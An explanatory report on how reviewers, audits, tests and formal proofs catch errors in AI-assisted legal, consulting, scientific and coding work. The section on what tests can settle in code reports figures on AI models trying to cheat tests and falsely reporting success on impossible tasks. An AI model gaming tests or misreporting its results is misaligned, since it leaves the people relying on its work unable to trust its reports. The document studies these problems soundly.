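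Models can also rely too heavily on another tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis program. Notes that falsely said a missing safety check was present lowered the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. When notes falsely said a safety check was missing, the models looked for the check and found it, and their accuracy never fell significantly.

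The models investigated unfavourable notes but accepted favourable ones, which is the wrong way round for a second checker, whose job is to find what the first one overlooked. A note such as "citations verified" could likewise discourage an AI from checking the citations in a brief. Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when it tested each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes were false. Another model gained half as much, which could have been chance. The simplest precaution is to withhold the first checker's verdict until the second has finished, as many breast-screening centres do.

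### Thirteen votes and 3.4 errors per million

Some developers promise far more from repeated checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a job into small steps and has several models do each step and vote on the answer. The paper says that if each model is wrong 5% of the time, 13 votes can reduce the error rate to 3.4 per million steps, the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing.

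The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. If so, the chance that at least seven of 13 are wrong is the sum of C(13, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(13 − *k*) for *k* from 7 to 13. That comes to about one in a million, which is better than the claim. The paper lists 3.4 per million among its experimental results, but according to an appendix, the error rates follow from this formula. Observing a rate that low would require checking the answers to hundreds of thousands of steps.

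Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. They give an upper limit on the system's error rate of

(1 − *ρ*) × (error rate if independent) + *ρp*

where *p* is the error rate of one model. They report a *ρ* of about 0.08 between different families of models. With *p* at 5%, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%. So their own formula allows up to 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the number they advertise. At the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, it allows 28,000, not much better than the 50,000 from a single model.

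To guarantee 3.4 per million by this formula, *ρ* would have to be below about 0.00005, yet the paper gives a tolerable correlation of 0.99. This appears to be an algebra error, because the paper's expression for the highest tolerable *ρ* is the one for 1 − *ρ*. The tests also used only three families of models, so some of the 13 votes had to be repeated answers from the same model. Patel and colleagues found higher correlations between such answers.

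Voting removes errors that models make at random. In one of the paper's examples, a model added up a column wrongly and the others outvoted it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't fix errors that all the models share. A firm could find out how common shared errors are by running the system on 1,000 steps with known answers. At 3.4 errors per million, the firm would almost certainly see none, while at 4,000 per million it should expect about four.

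## What AI errors at law and consulting firms show

Few professional firms publish tests of how well their checkers catch errors, so most of what outsiders know comes from errors the checkers missed. The best-documented example comes from Sullivan & Cromwell, which had money, skilled staff and detailed rules on AI.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court for liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Part of the motion was *ex parte*, meaning it asked the judge to act before the other side had notice. A week later, opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out errors in the motion.

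On 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) told Chief Judge Martin Glenn that the motion contained AI hallucinations. The partner who signed the letter apologised and described the firm's safeguards. Lawyers must complete two tracked training modules before they can use generative AI. In the training, the firm tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual requires them to check every answer and citation independently.

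The lawyers on this motion hadn't followed those rules. The firm also has a general procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone used AI, but it didn't catch the errors. The partner didn't say which tool the lawyers used, who reviewed the citations or how long the review took, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether a reviewer opened the cited cases.

A schedule attached to the letter lists the corrections, 21 of them to the motion. Some entries fix several mistakes. The table sorts the entries roughly, counting each one once by its most serious error.

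| Most serious error | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported quotation | 4 | The firm replaced a sentence "quoted" from a real case with a paraphrase |
| Wrong account of a ruling | 1 | A case cited for "granting discovery" had approved the service of a subpoena |
| Wrong or incomplete citation | 12 | The firm changed a volume number from 503 to 543 and the year from 2014 to 2016 |
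| Slip | 4 | Wrong capital letters, or a wrong paragraph number |

One of the four quotations was attributed to the Bankruptcy Code itself. To argue that the judge could act without hearing from the other side, the lawyers wrote in the original motion that section 1519(b) permits relief "on an ex parte basis". The real subsection contains no such line and instead bars the court from blocking police or regulatory action. The firm deleted the sentence with the invented quotation.

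A tool that only checks whether a case exists would have missed the worst of these errors, because the false quotations were attached to real authorities. The request was also *ex parte*, so a judge could have granted it before any opponent had a chance to read it and catch the errors.

The reviewers probably caught few errors or hardly looked, judging by the 21 errors left in the motion. If they had caught 90% of the errors, the draft would have started with about 210, which is hard to believe of a motion with about 60 paragraphs.

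The firm then reread everything else it had filed in the case and listed another 21 corrections to five documents. It called the errors clerical or non-substantive, apart from one citation that confused two legal provisions, and said it did not believe AI had caused them. Most were wrong page, section or paragraph numbers. But one footnote cited reports by the UN and Amnesty International with the right titles and plausible but wrong subtitles, a mistake that a language model or a person working from memory could easily make.

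If the firm is right about the cause, its ordinary review also misses many small human errors, and AI errors should be compared with those. The second reading is also evidence that the firm can find errors quickly when it looks for them. The partner learned of the problem on a Thursday evening, and by Saturday his team had reread six documents and listed corrections to each.

Judge Glenn does not appear to have issued any public ruling on the errors. Lat points out in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller, which caught them, had filed AI errors of its own the year before. The firm later missed AI errors in a brief by lawyers on its own side. This is only one firm, but lawyers have more reason to search an opponent's brief than an ally's, because an opponent's mistake gives them an advantage and raising an ally's is awkward.

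### The expert who corrected the punctuation

The Delaware brief described earlier, which still misdescribed cases after it was corrected, came from a lawyer who knew more about AI than most. He chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington firm. According to Brinsa, he was testing an AI search tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use, and he used it to help draft and shorten the brief. He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations. He didn't read the cases himself or recheck the citations after their review.

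The other side pointed out the errors on 27 January 2026. The lawyer filed the correction the next day, and a day later he assured the court that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will (2026), the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, gave an example of what was still wrong. The corrected brief cited a case for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries, such as company directors, nearly always align with the company's. That case is about spending company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the idea.

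By then he knew AI had put errors in the brief, and his opponents were reading every line, so ignorance and weak incentives don't explain the second mistake well. He may have been so sure of his argument that he saw no need to reread the case.

On 13 November, the date Brinsa gives, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm. More than 200 employees had completed AI ethics training before he filed the brief, and a policy from July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. The judge treated those safeguards as exceptional circumstances that excused the firm. She didn't order the lawyer to take a course, because he already led the firm's training. This account may be incomplete, since Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that another firm alleged inconsistencies in what Richards Layton had told the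 court.

The ruling gives every firm a legal reason to write a policy and train its staff, whether or not either one improves the checking.

### Fake cases on both sides

In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, the judge couldn't find six of the cases cited in three briefs, two from the defendant's lawyers and one from the plaintiff's. The *Sanctions Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi in June 2026 says that an out-of-state lawyer on each side wrote the briefs with AI and verified nothing. The briefs were then filed under the signature of a local lawyer on each side who hadn't checked the citations. One of the local lawyers had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and didn't know these ones were being filed.

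So two people had signed each brief, but no one had checked it. The formula for two checkers who miss the same errors doesn't apply here, because it assumes that both of them check the work.

All four lawyers learned from the judge, about a month after filing, that their own briefs cited invented cases. If either side noticed the other's invented cases, it didn't raise them. An opponent with a strong motive to find mistakes is a useful safeguard, but clients shouldn't count on it.

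One of the two drafters, a partner, ignored her firm's policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The judge also found that she knew her software wasn't built to cover Mississippi law. The other drafter said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, she filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

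The judge fined the four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each, removed them from the case and referred them for discipline. She also barred both drafters from her court for two years. The threat of such penalties evidently hadn't changed the Louisiana filings. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York lawyer who also kept using fake citations after someone had alerted him to the problem. He argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, which would still mean four bad ones in a brief with 40.

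### Other ways to miss an error

Several other cases add details that matter for anyone designing a review.

ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* describes a Kansas patent case in which one lawyer used ChatGPT without verifying its output, and the judge fined him and three colleagues a total of $12,000. She admonished a fifth, more junior lawyer but did not fine him because, according to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly, his supervisors neither expected him to check the substance nor told him to. Any of the five could have opened the cited cases, but the firms had apparently never settled whose job that was.

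Lawyers can also run out of time to check a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware federal case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken professional rules, but fined only the colleagues.

Software made for lawyers isn't a reliable safeguard either. In January, a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations. They came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026).

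Errors can also enter a brief when lawyers use AI to edit it after the research is finished. At the law firm Buchalter, an associate who had used AI for "wordsmithing" took the blame for invented cases, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. The Delaware lawyer had also used his tool to revise text. If a firm uses AI to edit a brief after checking the citations, it has to check them again.

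The fines in these cases are small, but a firm's other costs can be much larger. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a ruling about a firm that paid over $55,000 towards other parties' legal fees, had its lawyers investigate a colleague's other filings, and adopted a cite-checking policy. The court decided the firm had done enough to avoid a sanction. At $55,000 per missed error, the firm in the earlier calculation would expect to lose $4,400 a brief at a 90% catch rate and $440 at 99%, eleven times as much as before. These figures are too high if outsiders never discover most of the errors.

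Some lawyers hide their use of AI when their errors are found. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a brief with fabricated quotations. When the court asked for an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake but didn't disclose that he had used AI. Justice Department investigators concluded that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour. His case supports Sagan's worry that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

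### Consulting reports

Unlike a court filing, a consultant's report usually isn't checked by an opponent or a judge. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a A$440,000 report on the welfare system to a government department, which published it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist. The report also cited other invented works and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

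Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of the fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but readers can't easily judge how much a recommendation rests on evidence when some of the evidence was invented.

Later that year, The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found references to non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province for about C$1.6 million. In both cases, the consultants and the client missed the errors, and outsiders found them only after publication.

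Rudge caught the first error because he happened to know the supposed author's work. Most of Deloitte's reviewers, however careful, wouldn't have found the title strange. But they could have found the error by searching for the book, which takes a few minutes and no expertise in welfare law.

Consultants write many of their reports for private companies, which rarely publish them, so a reader like Rudge may never see an invented reference in one. The public cases are therefore an even poorer guide to how often consultants make such errors than court cases are to how often lawyers do.

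### Did the checks fail, or did nobody check?

Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, stresses that a second review also failed at Sullivan & Cromwell. He notes that many of the earlier incidents involved small firms or people without lawyers, while this one involved one of America's leading firms. On this reading, if a firm with that much talent and training can't keep invented law out of an important motion, other firms' promises of expert review aren't worth much.

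Others reply that the lawyers broke the rules, so these cases aren't a fair test of checking. Sullivan & Cromwell made this argument in its own letter, and the Mississippi judge likewise blamed lawyers who hadn't verified anything. Lat adds that these errors get less excusable every year, as the danger becomes better known and companies sell tools to catch fake citations. He discloses that he sits on the board of a company that sells one.

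To see what divides the two sides, it helps to split the catch rate in two:

catch rate = (share of errors in items that reviewers really check) × (share of those errors that they catch)

Suppose reviewers open the cited case for 80% of the errors and catch 95% of those. They then catch 76% of all the errors (0.80 × 0.95). Better reading skills could raise that to 80% at most, while opening every case would raise it to 95%.

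The incidents include hardly any cases in which a competent reviewer compared a claim with its source and still missed the error, so they are weak evidence that careful checking itself fails. In Mississippi, nobody read the citations. At Sullivan & Cromwell and in the first Delaware brief, someone may have read them, but the accounts don't describe how. The experiments on nurses and doctors are much better evidence that people miss errors while looking for them.

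The other side's reply is accurate about most of the incidents, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a client pays for the whole arrangement, including whether busy lawyers follow the rules in the week before a deadline. At a catch rate of 76%, about a quarter of the errors get through, and they matter just as much to the client even though most were in cases nobody opened. Reported compliance can also differ widely from actual compliance, as it did with the surgical checklist.

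The reply is also somewhat circular. Anyone who verified everything would by definition find every false citation, so any error that escapes proves that somebody broke the rule, and no number of escaped errors could count against the rule itself. High-reliability theory can have the same weakness. "Trust nothing and verify everything" describes the result the firm wants without giving anyone the time to achieve it.

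These incidents suggest that failing to check for errors is a more urgent problem than failing to find them when checking. The speed of Sullivan & Cromwell's second reading suggests that its lawyers could find such errors once they looked. But the Delaware correction shows that checking can fail too, even the day after a lawyer learns that his brief contains errors.

### What a count of incidents leaves out

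Mukunda reported in April 2026 that Charlotin's database held 1,333 cases, up from about 90 a year earlier. By late November, it held 2,334. These totals show that the problem is common enough to worry about, but no one can calculate a catch rate from them.

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors reviewers found before filing, and courts never see those errors. Estimating the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain an error is simpler, but it requires the total number of such briefs, which nobody has counted. The roughly 800 cases involving lawyers would amount to 0.8% of AI-assisted briefs if lawyers had filed 100,000 of them, and 0.008% if they had filed ten million. Either figure would leave out errors that nobody noticed.

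The apparent fall since the first quarter could also shrink if more cases from the summer and autumn turn up. The database grew by 1,001 cases between late April and late November, but the quarterly figures Robert reported add up to only 928 new cases from the start of April. If the two counts are comparable, at least 73 of the added cases were from before April and Charlotin found them late.

The count also depends on how hard people look for errors, which changes over time. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Arizona employment case in which the plaintiff's complaint, a response and a procedural motion contained fabricated citations. If more lawyers check their opponents' briefs, the count could rise even as the briefs improve.

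Lawyers don't always get paid for checking the other side's citations. ABA Journal reports that in a Puerto Rico case with at least 55 defective citations, the opposing firms asked for nearly $88,000 in fees and got $24,492. In a California case, the opposing lawyer hadn't noticed the fake citations and got no fees.

Fake citations are almost certainly over-represented in the public record, because they are easier to find than misstated cases and harder to defend. A lawyer accused of misstating a case can argue about what it means, as the Delaware lawyer did when he insisted that his authorities supported him, but no lawyer can defend an invented case that way. Suppose 1,000 briefs contain a fake case and another 1,000 contain a misstated one, and that outsiders report 30% of the fakes and 3% of the misstatements. The public record would then show 300 fakes and 30 misstatements, although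 the two were equally common. A firm that designed its checks around that record would buy a citation lookup tool and assume it had solved most of its problem.

Incidents are still useful for learning how checks fail. The Kansas case shows, even without a denominator, that a firm should name the person responsible for reading each citation. But a firm has to test its own checks to find out how often they fail.

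### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The firm appoints someone outside the review team to put known errors into a small share of its drafts. Reviewers know the firm does this, but not which drafts contain the errors. They review the work as usual, and the person who planted the errors counts how many they find.

Suppose the organiser plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 45. The estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about three percentage points either way. It takes longer to get a precise rate for a particular kind of error. If only ten of the 50 errors are misstated cases and reviewers catch nine of them, the 95% interval for that kind runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

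If the firm also logs which opinions each reviewer opened, the same test can measure separately how often reviewers check and how often they catch the errors they check. Suppose reviewers opened the relevant case for 40 of the 50 planted errors and caught 38 of those, but missed the ten errors whose cases they didn't open. They would have checked 80% of the errors and caught 95% of those they checked, so the firm should give them more time or clearer duties before giving them more training. If reviewers at another firm opened all 50 cases and caught 38 errors, the catch rate would also be 76%, but the problem would be that they failed to spot errors in cases they had opened.

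Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors and find 18 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 20 real errors (18 ÷ 0.90), so they missed about two. Software testers have long used this method, which they call *error seeding*. It assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only 45% of real errors, half the rate for planted ones, there were about 40 real errors and they missed about 22.

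The choice of errors therefore matters, because made-up case names alone would make reviewers look better than they are. The corrections in Sullivan & Cromwell's schedule would make a better starting set. They include a false statutory quotation, a misdescribed ruling and a wrong volume number, all of which real reviewers missed. The organiser should match the mix to the errors that the firm's current tool makes. Some should be omissions, such as a missing argument, which a reviewer can't find by checking citations one at a time.

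Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were in an emergency motion, and a firm that plants errors only in quiet weeks won't learn how well its reviewers catch them in emergencies. But planting errors in urgent work is dangerous, because a false citation could end up in court. A safer method is to keep a clean copy of every draft and have a program check the final version against the list of planted errors, blocking the filing if any remain. The firm could also run timed reviews of copies that nobody will file, though reviewers may realise that these are tests and try harder.

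### Blind audits and the rule of three

Firms can plant errors to test the reviewers, and they can test the finished work with a *blind audit*. After a brief passes normal review, an auditor checks it again against the sources without seeing the reviewers' notes. The firm picks the briefs at random, and reviewers don't know which ones it will pick.

This is best done after sign-off but before filing, when an error takes an hour to fix. Correcting one after filing may require a letter to the judge, which gives lawyers who dread writing that letter a reason not to look for errors.

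If the auditors check *n* briefs and find no errors, the true share of faulty briefs, *p*, may still be above zero, because the sample may not include any of the faulty ones. The chance of *n* clean audits is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest *p* that gives this result at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

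After 140 clean audits, the limit is 3/140, or about 2.1%. A firm that files 500 briefs a year could still be filing about ten faulty ones. The table shows how many clean audits a firm needs for tighter limits, and how many hours those audits take at 40 citations per brief and fifteen minutes per citation.

| Clean audits in a row | Upper limit on faulty briefs | Auditors' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 300 |
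| 140 | 2.1% | 1,400 |
| 375 | 0.8% | 3,750 |
| 3,750 | 0.08% | 37,500 |

In the earlier example, reviewers with a 90% catch rate let errors through in 7.7% of briefs. A firm with that catch rate would have about a one in 75,000 chance of passing 140 audits in a row, so 140 clean audits rule it out. They don't establish a 99% catch rate, which leaves errors in 0.8% of briefs. Establishing that takes 375 clean audits, and a firm with a 99% catch rate has only about a 5% chance of passing them all. To demonstrate a 99.9% catch rate, a firm would need more than seven years' worth of error-free briefs.

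An audit that finds one error is still useful, but the upper limit on the error rate rises. With one faulty brief in 140, that limit is about 3.4%. The firm has to report that figure rather than call the error a special case and restart the count from zero.

All of this assumes that the auditors find every error. If they notice only 80% of faulty briefs, the limit after 140 clean audits rises from 2.1% to about 2.7%. They may do much worse on errors the reviewers have already missed. If they notice only 20% of faulty briefs, the limit is nearly 11%. A firm can test its auditors with planted errors as well, and should include some that its reviewers have missed.

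The rule also assumes that the error rate stays the same during the audits. A firm that audits 12 briefs a month needs almost a year to reach 140. If the supplier of its drafting tool changes the model twice in that time, the sample mixes three error rates, and only the last few months of audits cover the tool the firm now uses.

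## Can experts judge AI work at the limit of their own skill?

Planted errors and blind audits work because somebody knows the right answer. A law firm's auditor, for example, can check a citation by opening the case. But if an AI system has done a calculation that only a few specialists could do, the auditor has to redo it to find a mistake, and may get it wrong herself.

AI developers face this problem daily, because AI now does a growing share of their research and writes most of their code, which their engineers still have to judge. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an Anthropic employee who had "barely written a line of code" since the company's Fable model came out, and another who had joined about a month earlier and written almost none.

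### When the answer key is wrong

For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Each specialist also supplied a solution, and nearly all the answers were numerical and hard to guess. Five AI systems tried the problems without human help. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest solved 21.

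Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra's answer was right in every case.

Many of the specialists had adapted the problems from their own recent papers, so few people were better placed to get the answers right. Their mistakes were discovered because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If the specialists had reviewed Astra's work by comparing it with their own, they would have rejected correct answers.

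If an AI system is right 98% of the time and an expert 90%, and their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong answer, they will disagree on about 11.8% of problems. The AI is right in about 83% of those disagreements and the expert in about 15%. An expert who always overrules the AI lowers accuracy from 98% to 90%, and one who always defers to it catches none of its errors. But all of the AI's errors are among the disagreements, so the expert can find them by carefully reworking that 11.8%, ideally with a colleague who hasn't seen either answer.

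This method misses errors that the expert and the AI share. If Astra and a specialist had relied on the same faulty formula from the literature, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them. The method can also miss a bad argument that produces a correct number. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't establish that a derivation is valid.

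Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests for AI. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six of these tests. On the three tests drawn from existing exercises and exams, the auditors reviewed 152 questions that a leading model had apparently failed, and attributed only four of the failures to the model. Many of the others were crude grading mistakes. For example, one grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6*P*/18.

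Grading capable AI is a better test of experts' judgment than grading software that can't do algebra. In a condensed-matter theory test written by specialists, auditors had to repair 29 of the 50 questions and drop another, often because the question left out information needed to solve it. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%.

Some of the corrected scores may be a little too high. On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues audited a question only if every attempt by one model had been marked wrong. A wrong answer that matched a wrong key would therefore still count as correct.

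### Errors that peer reviewers missed

Experts also miss errors in each other's work, even when no AI is involved. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. They looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

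Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of those. The error-seeding method described earlier then gives an estimate of about 6.5 real mistakes per paper on average (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). That estimate is rough because all 60 sampled papers had at least one flag that the checker considered serious, and because the people confirming the flags were judging claims they had been given, which makes it easier to agree.

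Most of the mistakes were minor. But the checker found at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% of papers at one conference, 31% at the other and 36% in the journal. In one paper, the authors described a dataset of about 300,000 items as containing 30 million. In another, the proof of a theorem relied on a step that didn't follow.

AI authorship can't explain most of this. At one of the conferences, papers averaged 4.1 flags in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT became popular, and 5.2 in 2025. Reviewers have also had far more to read, since submissions to that conference grew from 1,013 for 2018 to 19,619 for 2026.

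These numbers don't give a catch rate, because nobody recorded how many mistakes reviewers found before publication. Conference reviewers also have little to lose if they miss a mistake, so they are a poor stand-in for a team with strong incentives. The researchers who wrote the papers are a better stand-in, because they had put their reputations behind the work and understood it better than anyone else, and they missed the mistakes too.

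### What tests can settle in code

Software can also look right and fail in a case that nobody considered. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, got past expert review long before AI wrote much code. At the end of 2011, a reviewer accepted a change that didn't compare a message's stated length with its real length. Attackers could use the flaw to read passwords from a server's memory, and nobody reported it publicly until April 2014.

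Automatic tests let people check code they couldn't have written. An engineer who doesn't understand a new routing algorithm can still run it on a thousand maps and compare its routes with known shortest ones. She learns a lot about how it performs on those maps, but less about how it would handle a one-way bridge if none of them included one.

An AI system can also pass tests without doing the job. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tasks can't be passed honestly, so the rates on ordinary work are probably much lower. But a reviewer who sees only that every test passed can't tell whether the code does the job or was written just to pass the tests. Hiding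 some tests from the AI helps, as long as someone has thought of the right ones to hide.

Reading all the code may take too long. If an engineer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and an agent writes 6,000 lines a day, she needs 20 hours to read one day's output. The team then has to choose which parts to read, and must know the system well enough to guess where an error would do the most harm. Engineers may find that harder once they no longer write the code themselves.

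In some jobs, though, people who know the work well can evidently still see that current models fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although this doesn't show how many faults the reviewers overlooked.

### Proofs that a machine can check

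Mathematicians have a much stronger check in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A person or an AI system writes out an argument in complete logical detail, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the definitions and basic axioms. The program checks the last step of a long proof as reliably as the first, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a Lean version. Chandra and colleagues also cite a formal version of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They note that some people who prompted AI agents to solve open mathematical problems had no formal mathematical expertise.

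Formal proofs are the best example of work that people can check even when it is beyond their own skill. Once Lean accepts a proof, people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. Far more mathematicians can read a few pages of definitions than could check a completely new construction line by line.

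Those definitions can still contain a subtle error. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing 1 by 0 also gives 0. These conventions are convenient and harmless to people who know them, but they can change the meaning of a statement that looks familiar. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. If someone defines a type of network so strictly that no such network exists, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all networks of that type.

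Programmers can use the same approach to prove that software meets a written specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof that it does would be valid. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

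A hospital's records system is harder to specify than sorting because its designers would have to write down what should happen when two patients share a name, a doctor changes a dose halfway through a shift or the network fails. A formal proof would not cover any requirements they forgot to include.

Other professional work can't be specified this way at all. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a court opinion, but no one has formally defined what makes a legal argument help the client. Physicists can prove that a result follows from their equations, but they need experiments to learn whether the equations describe the world.

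### Judging research with no answer key

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, divide research tasks into *crisp* ones, where experts can agree on what counts as success, and *fuzzy* ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define "bus" precisely. The hard ones are those where human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies.

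Choosing which research to do is one such task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could do it as well as people who study AI safety. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

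The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the label is the proposal that one researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues used only pairs where that researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

| What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Researchers with other researchers, before discussion | 53% |
| Researchers with other researchers, after discussion, where confidence was strong | 68% |
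| Other researchers with the labels on the final 92 pairs (estimate) | 77% |
| Best AI model, Fable 5, with the same labels | 60% |

Random guesses would match the labels 50% of the time, so the researchers hardly agreed before discussion. Filtering out the close calls raised agreement to 77%, so that figure reflects how well experts agree on clear cases. It is also an indirect measure. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

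Nobody carried out the proposed research, so each label records which proposal a confident researcher thought was better, and the test measures how well a model predicts that opinion. Such predictions could be useful to a team that wants quick feedback like its senior staff would give. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose a point every time it correctly disagreed with a label.

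Suppose every pair has a better proposal and each researcher picks it independently with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time. Even a perfect judge would score only about 87% on the test, and a model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

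If the researchers share a mistaken belief, they can agree with one another much more often than they are right. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. Anyone who doubted the aether would have lost marks on a test based on those physicists' opinions.

Baig and colleagues cite other researchers who avoided this problem by scoring research judgement against the results of later experiments. But this method works only for questions that an experiment can settle, and many questions in AI safety concern systems that nobody has built yet.

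The gap between 77% and 60% is also uncertain, because 92 pairs is a small sample. A model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Based on the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably resolve many of these. More careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

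A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The paper's schedule supports this, with 150 minutes for 15 proposals. Experts with a full day might agree more, so *TASTE* is better evidence about hurried review than about the limit of expert judgement.

### Checking automated safety research

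Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, discussed what this problem means for AI safety in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers hope AI will do much of it, because human researchers may not keep up with more capable systems. Someone would then have to judge whether the AI's research is good. Carlsmith thought developers had a real chance of succeeding, but also many ways to fail.

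He distinguished between evaluating the output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer might check the argument in an AI-written paper, or might look at how the AI system was trained and what it did while working. Examining the process could help when a paper is too difficult to judge directly, but the reviewer then needs good reason to believe that a sound process leads to sound results on this kind of question.

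Carlsmith was more hopeful about what he called "number-go-up" research, where success means improving a score that is easy to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives examples such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Anyone can check the score, so even an untrusted AI system could do the work. But people still have to decide whether the score measures anything important. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, don't reduce to a score.

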